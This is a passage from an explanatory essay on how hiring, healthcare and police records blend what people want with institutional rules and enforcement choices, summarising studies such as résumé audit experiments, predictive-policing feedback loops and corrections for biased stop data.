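| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the algorithm became only somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

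This is the most encouraging result among these cases, because changing the target produced most of the improvement without any new statistical technique. But the new target, a count of chronic conditions, also comes from records. Someone who can't get to a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count may still understate need in the groups with the worst access. The researchers reduced this concern by also comparing blood tests and blood pressure, which showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

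Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. A learner that used the enrolment records to infer doctors' priorities would therefore learn largely from the algorithm. If it used spending to infer how much patients want care, its estimates would be lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients.

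### Gaps that come from ranking

Rotterdam investigated the top 10% of its list, and the hospital automatically admitted the top 3%. Strict cut-offs like these can create large differences between groups even if every score is correct. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses a simple model to show why. In the model, an agency puts people into categories, serves the highest category first and moves down until it runs out of places. Everyone within a category has the same chance of getting a place.

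Suppose 100 refugees and 100 other people need housing, and the city puts families first. Of the refugees, 60 are in families, compared with 40 of the others. If there are 50 places, all go to people in families, so 30 refugees and 20 others get one, and refugees are 1.5 times as likely to be housed. If there are 150 places, everyone in a family gets one, and so do half of the single people. Then 80 refugees and 70 others are housed, a ratio of 1.14. The rule is the same in both cases, but the relative gap is much larger when housing is scarce.

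Moon and Guha applied the model to shelter data from a large North American city, in an example with enough housing for 5% of the people in shelters. Refugees had a 5.5% chance of getting a place and everyone else 4.4%, a relative gap of about 26%. Reserving 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults halved the gap to 13%. They chose those shares arbitrarily, and the example isn't a record of how the city allocates housing.

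A learner that saw only who got housed might infer that the city favours refugees, and favours them more in bad years than in good ones. In the model, officials have no view about refugees. To learn this, the learner would need the ranking rule, the number of places and each applicant's family status.

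## What do hiring records show about merit and about what employers want?

Like the shelter system in the previous section, employers have more applicants than places, but they rarely rank people by a published rule. Instead, a recruiter reads a résumé and decides. The resulting hiring records look like evidence of both who is good at the job and what employers want.

A hiring file typically holds the application, the decisions to interview and hire, a manager's later ratings and the date the person left. For rejected applicants, it stops at the rejection. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied such files from a large American company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. In 2016 and 2017, the company received 48,719 applications and interviewed 2,617 people. Only 296 of the applicants had job performance ratings. These ratings are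 selective labels, and nobody knows how well the other 99% of applicants would have done the work.

A developer who wants a model to find good applicants has to choose which entry in the file it should predict:

| What the model predicts | Applicants with this entry | Whose judgement it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a recruiter offers an interview | 48,719 | Recruiters who read résumés |
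| Whether an interview leads to a hire | 2,617 | Interviewers, and candidates who accept or decline |
| Performance rating | 296 | Managers who rate staff |

Li and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. Some developers train a model to predict the recruiter's decision, which gives them data on every applicant. Others predict hiring, but count everyone the firm didn't interview as someone it wouldn't have hired. Both methods assume the recruiters' rejections were correct.

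Ratings combine the rater's preferences with the effects of earlier selection, even though they seem closer to merit than hiring decisions do. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and each group has one person at every skill level from 1 to 100. An employer that is reluctant to hire women takes the best 20 men and the best 10 women. The men hired have an average skill of 90.5 and the women 95.5, so a model trained on fair ratings would predict higher ratings for women, although the two groups of applicants were equally skilled. If managers also mark every woman down by 5 points, the average ratings are equal and show no sign of either bias.

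### Programs that copied selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used an early program of this kind to choose applicants for interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) described the case in an editorial, *A blot on the profession*. A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote the program to save work and make selection more consistent. He analysed how the selectors graded applicants and adjusted the program to match. By 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs, and by 1982 it was making all the initial selections.

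The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave lower scores to women and ethnic minorities, regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. Two senior lecturers reported the program in December 1986, and the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. One of the lecturers, Collier, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that colleagues ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of becoming a professor.

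The program discriminated because it closely matched the selectors' grades. It was good evidence of what the selectors preferred but poor evidence of who would make a good doctor. Admission figures alone wouldn't have exposed the discrimination. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. To detect discrimination from such figures, a learner would also need to know who applied to each school and how well qualified they were.

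Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is a better-known case but harder to interpret. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team had been building it since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms about women as neutral, but couldn't be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The results were also almost random. Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

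A shortage of women in the data doesn't fully explain this. If 1,000 men and 100 women apply and a company hires 10% of each, a model trained to predict hiring would gain no accuracy by marking women down. It would learn to mark them down if the company had hired a smaller share of the women than of the men. It might also mark them down if the developers scored applicants by their resemblance to past résumés, because the word "women's" would be rare in those résumés. In the first case the model copies the recruiters' preference for men, and in the second it creates a preference the recruiters may never have had. The Reuters report doesn't show which happened, so the tool is weak evidence of what Amazon's recruiters wanted.

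### Are human selectors any better?

A common reply to such cases is that human selectors are biased too. The St George's selectors plainly were, and they weren't unusual. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. It found that, after allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests selectors were reacting to names.

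The most direct support comes from an experiment that didn't need employers' files. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications for each job. In each pair, they randomly gave one applicant a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, so differences in qualifications can't explain a consistent gap in employers' responses.

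Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the average rate for Black applicants. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly identified companies to 5%.

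On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap in response rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. A learner that pooled all the employers would wrongly infer that none of them cared about an applicant's sex.

The gaps varied little between the outside suppliers of companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. This also supports the reply about human bias. Racial gaps were much smaller at companies that used the same phone numbers to call applicants, a sign of centralised recruiting. The same people might therefore discriminate less under different procedures. If so, the gap isn't a fixed measure of what an employer values.

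The experiment measures how employers act, but not why. A manager might dislike Black applicants, wrongly expect them to do worse, or think that customers will object to them. Gaps were larger in industries with more jobs that involve dealing with people, which is consistent with the last explanation. The experiment also covers only the first contact, so it can't show whom the companies would have hired.

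### Managers who overrule a test

Selectors can also make poor choices without discriminating by race or sex. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test was an online questionnaire about applicants' skills, personality and how they would handle situations at work. A testing company rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), based on which answers had predicted performance. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked.

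The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training, and half of all workers who left did so within 99 days.

The researchers then counted exceptions, where a manager hired someone with a lower rating while a higher-rated applicant went unhired, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each passes over four greens for one yellow, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so the manager's exception rate is 40%. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%.

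An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with workers who stayed about 6% less long. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The researchers also followed applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Among those passed over for a red, greens stayed about 14% longer than the red and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that difference could be chance.

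In the study's model, a manager hires the applicants with the highest expected value of

U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the manager, and *k* is how much *b* sways the manager. Suppose one applicant has *a* = 10 and *b* = 0. Another has *a* = 6 but plays the manager's favourite sport, so *b* = 8. A manager with *k* = 0.25 values them at 7.5 and 6.5 and hires the first, while one with *k* = 0.5 values them at 5 and 7 and hires the second.

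In the study, *b* can stand for either a preference or a mistake, and hiring choices alone don't show which. The study is therefore good evidence that many exceptions didn't help the firms, but it can't show what the managers wanted.

The firms' data also left out job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where greens turned the job down. But the result held among groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Length of stay is an imperfect measure of merit, since a good worker may leave for a better job. For about a quarter of the workers, though, the researchers also had output per hour, and they found no sign that exceptions raised it. Managers' judgment may still be a better guide than a test for complex jobs or teamwork, which the study didn't cover.

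### Interviewing people the firm used to reject

Li and colleagues used the company's files to compare its recruiters with two screening models. The first was an ordinary model, which picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The second also valued what the company could learn from an interview. It gave each applicant a score of

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty about that prediction

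Uncertainty is higher for applicants who differ from those already in the data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and another has 15% with an uncertainty of 5. Their scores are about 24 and 25, so the second gets the interview. The result then goes into the training data, and similar applicants get a smaller bonus in future.

The researchers tested both models on nearly 40,000 applications from 2018 and early 2019, and had them choose as many people as the recruiters did.

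| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model that values learning | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

The company never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so the researchers estimated their hiring rates from interviewees with similar résumés. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't capture. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the few people the strict ones let through should have been hired more often than those the lenient ones let through, but they weren't. A later section describes how researchers use the same kind of variation to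 study bail decisions.

The models' advantage over recruiters is large enough to be convincing, but the trial was a reconstruction. The models could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed, and neither model clearly improved during the test period.

"Hired" also means that the company's interviewers liked the candidate and the candidate accepted the offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that interviewers may be biased, and describe their test as whether the models improve the company's decisions by its "own revealed preference metrics". But the company's decisions didn't reveal a single set of preferences. Among people who got an interview, those whom recruiters would have been keenest to invite were, if anything, slightly less likely to be hired. A learner that inferred what the company wanted from its interview invitations would therefore reach different conclusions than one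 that used its job offers.

Ratings could in principle show which group of employees was right. Among 180 hires with usable ratings, those recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating, but the sample is small and highly selected.

The study partly supports the reply about human selectors, because both models outperformed the recruiters. But the ordinary model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. If selectors are biased or mistaken, employers have reason to look for other ways of choosing people, but also reason not to train a model on the selectors' decisions.

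### Workday and language models

Screening software makes it harder to tell whose preferences a rejection reflects. This question is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit against a company that sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, according to HR Dive. He and other applicants allege that the tools discriminate by race, age, sex and disability.

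In May 2025, a federal court in California gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the claim had to meet only a "low bar" for this approval. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

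In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiffs add claims under California law. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false, and that its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

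The claim about employment gaps shows why leaving out protected traits may not be enough. A gap may mean illness, childcare or a year of travel. An employer that marks applicants down for gaps because it wants committed staff will also turn away people who have been ill, even if it has nothing against them. A learner that saw only the rejections couldn't tell whether they came from such a rule, from the software's ranking or from a recruiter who read the résumé.

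Many tests of language models as résumé screeners use Kline and colleagues' method of changing the name and keeping the qualifications the same, but the results differ. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used three models to match résumés with job descriptions. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female names in only 11%. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés. Women scored higher than similar men, while Black men scored lower than similar white men.

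Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructing language models to avoid bias worked in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. A rejection by one of these models may therefore depend on the wording of the task, and needn't reflect any employer's preference.

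Hiring software can influence decisions even when a person makes the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people chose its candidates up to 90% of the time. An employer's file would list all of these as human decisions. To separate the recruiter's preferences from the software's influence, a learner would need to know what the software recommended, and preferably have some decisions that recruiters made without seeing a recommendation.

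## What do police records show about crime and about what communities want?

Police files reflect the decisions of even more people than hiring files do, many of them outside the police. A victim decides whether to report a burglary, and an officer decides whether to write the report down. Officers also find some offences themselves, by choosing whom to stop.

| From | To | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
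| A crime | A reported crime | Victims and witnesses |
| A reported crime | A recorded crime | Officers who take the report |
| A person the police see | A stop | Patrol officers, and the commanders who sent them there |
| A recorded crime or a stop | An arrest | Officers, within the law and their orders |

Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The paper also cites research on Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to report crimes. A low crime count could therefore reflect police rejecting reports in some areas and residents not reporting crimes in others.

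A value learner might use arrests and crime reports to infer which conduct society condemns, and calls to the police to infer where people want officers. But crime reports are a poor guide to what society condemns. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a US government survey in which victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. A learner that treated reporting rates as a measure of how bad victims thought each crime was would infer that Americans find robbery worse than rape. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisals, know the offender or expect the police to dismiss it as trivial.

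Burglary victims usually call the police, but people carrying drugs don't report themselves, so drug arrests depend mostly on where officers look. As with the silly rules in an earlier section, how often officials enforce a rule doesn't show how much people care about it.

Calls depend on trust as well as need. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that people report more crime when they see the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. If officers become more courteous, residents may report a larger share of crimes, and a learner could mistake the extra reports for a rise in crime. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies for Bolivia, avoids this mistake by counting crimes and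 reports separately, but a real police force can't count crimes that nobody reports.

A low number of calls doesn't show that residents want the police to stay away, either. In Gallup's *Black Americans Want Police to Retain Local Presence* (2020), 61% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, and 20% wanted them to spend more. Yet fewer than one in five were very confident that local officers would treat them with courtesy and respect. Someone who wants more officers and better treatment can't express both wishes by choosing whether to call.

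Poor or Black neighbourhoods don't always report less crime, so a learner can't correct for underreporting by assuming that they do. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairs. Other research linked neighbourhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

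### People the police never stopped

Knox and Mummolo (2020), in *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias*, point out that officers may see hundreds or even thousands of people in a shift, and that most of these encounters leave no record. The missing records matter even to a researcher who only wants to know how officers treat the people they stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed that if officers discriminate when choosing whom to stop, comparing the force they use on the people they stopped will understate discrimination.

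In an invented example, police see 1,000 white people and 1,000 people from a minority, and the two groups behave the same way. Officers stop everyone who seems to be committing a serious offence, but they stop only people from the minority for jaywalking.

| | White | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops for serious offences | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 30 | 30 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 0 | 50 |
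| Force used in those stops | 0 | 5 |
| Force as a share of all stops | 30% | 23.3% |

Officers used force on five members of the minority who would have been ignored if they had been white. But an analyst who had only the totals would conclude that officers were gentler with the minority, because the jaywalking stops rarely turn violent and so lower the minority's average rate of force.

The correction needs one more number, ρ (rho), the share of minority stops that officers wouldn't have made if the person had been white. Here it is 50/150, or one third. If white people had been in those 150 encounters, officers would have stopped only two thirds of them, and would have used force on those at the white rate. The extra force per minority stop is therefore

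minority rate − (1 − ρ) × white rate = 0.233 − 0.667 × 0.30 = 0.033

That is 5 in 150, the right answer.

The average effect of race across all 250 stops is harder to find, because it also depends on how officers would have treated the 100 white people if those people had belonged to the minority. All 100 were stopped for serious offences, and the totals don't show how much of the force against minority people occurred in such stops. Knox and colleagues assume that force is at least as likely in these stops as in discretionary ones. The rate of force against minority people in serious stops must then lie between 23.3%, if force was equally common in both kinds of stop, and 35%, if all 35 uses of force occurred in the 100 serious stops. Compared with the white rate of 30%, the effect on the white group would be between −6.7 and +5 percentage points. Averaging this with the 3.3 points for the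 minority group, weighted by group size, gives bounds of −0.7 and +4 points. The true effect in the example is 2 points. The bounds include zero but exclude the −6.7 points that the simple comparison suggests.

### What the correction changed in New York

Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2003 and 2013. They were reanalysing a study in which the economist Roland Fryer compared the force police used on people of different races after a stop. Data on race and force alone are consistent with almost any value of ρ, so Knox and colleagues took estimates of ρ from earlier research. One study implied that 32% of stops of Black people and 35% of stops of Hispanic people couldn't be explained by differences in arrest rates. Another compared how often stops turned up evidence of a crime, and implied a figure of at least 34% for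 Black people.

Officers used force on Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in these stops. The simple comparison attributes about 10% of these cases to discrimination, while the corrected estimate is 39%. For handcuffing, the correction raises the estimated number of discriminatory cases from about 10,000 to 56,000.

The article originally stated that officers pushed Hispanic people against a wall at least 26 more times per 1,000 encounters because of their ethnicity. An *Erratum* (2020) corrected this to 22, compared with 2.4 in the simple analysis. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reported that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the table of bounds for Black people. The revised numbers differ slightly, and the conclusions are the same.

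The size of the correction depends on ρ and on four assumptions. Officers must record every use of force. They must never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person go. Force must be at least as likely in stops they would make regardless of race as in stops they would make only if the person were a minority. Finally, the police must meet white and minority people in comparable circumstances, once the analysis accounts for things like place and time. Knox and colleagues call this last assumption strong, and it can't be tested with stop records. If officers in one precinct see more serious offences by one group, and the data don't capture the difference, the correction will be wrong.

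Critics defend a different assumption in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Johann Gaebler, William Cai and colleagues, 2022), which argues that researchers can measure discrimination in a later decision even if an earlier one was biased, provided that the data include what the later decision-maker knew. The assumption that the data include this is plausible for a prosecutor who decides whether to charge someone mainly by reading the police file, because a researcher can read the same file. It is less plausible for a patrol officer, whose suspicion or fear may lead to both the stop and the use of force without being recorded. The method also measures only discrimination in the later decision. In the example above, it would correctly find no bias in how officers treat people stopped for serious offences, but it would miss the five uses of force that began with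 a discriminatory stop.

Kher and Hardin (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data*, object that Knox and colleagues treat gaps in the records as random. Kher and Hardin found that the gaps weren't random in a large collection of American stop data. Police in Seattle almost never recorded a driver's race, and drivers' ages in Charlotte clustered at multiples of five, probably because officers were guessing. Different assumptions about drivers whose race is missing can fundamentally change estimates of bias. This makes the New York percentages less certain, but it doesn't make the simple comparison more reliable, because that comparison uses the same incomplete records.

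Records of uneventful encounters would help more than better formulas. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to sample passing cars and then checking which ones the police stopped. Knox (2021) describes a study of 2.9 million shifts in Chicago, including uneventful ones. The study found that officers from marginalised groups used substantially less force, particularly against minority civilians. When the researchers left out the uneventful shifts, as the usual data do, the results could be inaccurate.

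### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. If it learns from crimes that patrols discover, its forecasts affect the data it later learns from. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this problem using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that resembled Oakland's, then compared these estimates with police records. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

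Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading American vendor, on the police records for 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, the researchers increased the number of crimes observed by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the new counts back into it. The algorithm assigned an increasingly high probability to most crime being in the places it had already targeted.

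Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's reply that it doesn't predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but it supports the argument that drug arrests are poor evidence of drug use. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum explains that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. She accepts that people don't always use drugs at home, but notes that the feedback in the second simulation doesn't depend on where they use them.

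The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not use actual PredPol forecasts. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles, the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have relied on the same skewed records.

Patrols may also prevent crime without producing many new records. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, though officers made only four arrests during some 20,000 patrols. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the Pittsburgh team predicted only serious violence because reports of it depend less on whether police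 are nearby. Feedback is therefore a bigger danger for drug possession than for robbery.

### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically why such feedback can run out of control. In their model, one officer patrols two districts, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

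Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With equal numbers of balls, the chance of adding a ball is 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% for A and 0.5 × 0.11 = 5.5% for B. The table shows what happens as B's share grows.

| B's share of the urn | Chance of adding a ball for A | Chance of adding a ball for B | B's expected share of new balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 52.4% |
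| 60% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 90.8% |

B's expected share of new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its share tends to keep rising. In the long run, the officer goes to B almost every day, although B has only 52.4% of the crime. If the districts have equal crime rates, the outcome depends on luck and on the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split between the districts is equally likely.

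The correction is for the officer to draw a second ball after finding a crime and record the crime only if the two colours differ. When B has 90% of the balls, the officer records 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. The chance of adding a ball is then 1.0% × 0.9 = 0.90% for A and 9.9% × 0.1 = 0.99% for B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. The officer discards about 83% of the discoveries overall. Giving each discovery less weight where patrols are more frequent would achieve the same balance without discarding any.

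Residents' reports reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Suppose B has three times as much crime as A, with rates of 30% and 10%, and the model gives residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight. B ends up with about 82% of patrols instead of 75%, according to Ensign and colleagues' formula.

They also tested the correction on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. The area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between them. When the urn model used only discovered crimes, it sent every patrol there, but with the correction it settled near 56.7%. Filtering PredPol's input in a similar way made its forecasts fluctuate around that figure. But the researchers assumed that both reports and discoveries reflect the true crime rates, and they warn that the correction might not work otherwise.

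### When victims' reports mislead

Akpinar and colleagues showed that software that learns from victims' reports instead of arrests can still misdirect patrols if people in some districts report less. Vendors often cite their use of victims' reports in response to concerns about feedback. Suppose one district has 100 robberies and residents report 20, while another has 60 and residents report 30. Software that learns from reports will send more patrols to the second district. This happens even if patrols never influence the data, so the urn correction can't help.

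One simulation of how crime reporting affects hot spot predictions used crime and reporting rates from a survey of about 10,000 people in 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. The prediction model closely resembled the process that generated the simulated crimes, so that errors from a poor choice of model would be small. Predicted hot spots still moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where crime was high or medium and people reported more of it. Some residents would therefore get too few patrols and others too many.

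Local surveys could help correct the figures, but they are rare. The US crime survey publishes reporting rates for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, which is too coarse for planning patrols within a city. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead compares an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. This could show an auditor where to look, but the paper warns that an unusual pattern isn't an estimate of missing crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), on Baltimore, acknowledges that it treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. Its results therefore can't establish how unequal reporting would affect the city.

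Predictive policing has outlasted its best-known vendor. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, but Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that almost three quarters of British police forces had used some form of crime prediction. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban applies to predictions about individuals, so police can generally still use forecasts about places.

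### Officers who record the wrong race

The methods above assume that what officers do write down is roughly true. Luh (*Not so black and white*, 2022) found evidence that some Texas highway troopers deliberately recorded Hispanic drivers as white. A common test for bias compares how often searches of different groups find contraband. If searches of Hispanic drivers succeed less often, troopers may be searching them on weaker grounds. A trooper can pass this test by recording Hispanic drivers as white when a search finds nothing.

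Suppose a trooper finds contraband on 30 of the 100 Hispanic drivers he searches and on 40 of the 100 white drivers. If he records 25 of the failed Hispanic searches as white, the Hispanic success rate becomes 30/75, or 40%, and the white rate becomes 40/125, or 32%. The records now suggest a bias against white drivers.

Luh estimated each driver's race from their name and home address, using data on searches from 2010 to 2015. Honest mistakes should be about as common after successful searches as after failed ones. But drivers who were probably Hispanic were 9% more likely to be recorded as white when the search had failed. An early draft, *Not So Black and White* (Luh, 2019), estimated that troopers had misrecorded race in 24% of 130,240 searches, and that over half of these cases involved Hispanic drivers recorded as white after a failed search. Comparing failed and successful searches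 gives better evidence of intent than the 24% estimate does, though troopers may also fill in forms more carefully when they expect a case to go to court.

Further evidence came after journalists exposed the practice in November 2015 and the department told troopers to ask drivers for their race instead of judging it themselves. Among the most biased troopers, the recorded success rate for searches of Hispanic drivers then fell by 10 percentage points relative to their unbiased colleagues. The department had been publishing search results by race every year, so troopers knew that others might use the figures to judge them. This is an example of Campbell's law, and a learner that used these figures to infer troopers' attitudes would have been most wrong about the most biased ones.

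A 2026 conference paper, *Crisis Control through Administrative Records*, matched 735,166 Florida traffic stops with voter records, which list drivers' self-reported race. Most mismatches between that and the race officers recorded involved Asian and Hispanic drivers, whose race officers may find harder to judge. Officers normally recorded Black drivers correctly, but from early 2012 until 2014 they recorded unusually many of them as white. The increase followed the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, in Florida in February 2012. The paper concludes that officers were protecting the reputation of the police. The timing and direction of the errors support this but can't show what individual officers intended.

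Florida's current records raise similar doubts. WLRN's *‘Data masking’?* (2026) examined 107 traffic cases from one state trooper who patrolled a mostly Hispanic city. He recorded 87 drivers as white, 19 as Black, one as "other" and none as Hispanic. Court clerks later changed at least seven entries from white to Hispanic. The trooper's personnel file contained no complaints, but a local immigrant group said it had repeatedly heard that troopers were using minor traffic stops to check people's immigration status. A learner relying on the file alone might take the lack of complaints as a sign that residents were satisfied with him.

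Misrecording drivers' ethnicity can also exaggerate a disparity. *New report exposes stark racial disparities in Florida traffic stops* (2026), by the civil rights group ACLU of Florida, found that Hispanic drivers stopped by the Florida Highway Patrol had 2.1 times higher odds of arrest. If troopers stop 100 Hispanic drivers, arrest 10, and record 40 of the other 90 as white, the apparent arrest rate for Hispanic drivers rises from 10% to 17%. If they mostly record the arrested drivers as white, the rate falls. Nobody can tell whether the published figure is too high, too low or accurate without checking a sample of stops.

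Some police data are becoming more complete. After a local group, PEACE, pressed him, the sheriff of Palm Beach County agreed to record the race and other characteristics of drivers who receive only a verbal warning. Such warnings ended 23% of 140,824 stops, according to Stet News' *PEACE receives initial data on sheriff’s office traffic stops* (2026), so about 32,000 stops that would once have gone undocumented now have a record. The data still leave out drivers whom deputies saw but didn't stop. PEACE's request is more direct evidence of what some residents want from the police than any of the stops.

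## Which methods can separate preferences from policy and enforcement?

Police stops, benefit awards and hiring decisions depend on what people want, what institutions allow and what officials choose to enforce. To separate these influences, researchers look for situations where one changes while the others stay the same. If they can't find any, they can calculate the range of explanations consistent with the records, or check the records against a source the institution doesn't control.

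### Strict and lenient judges

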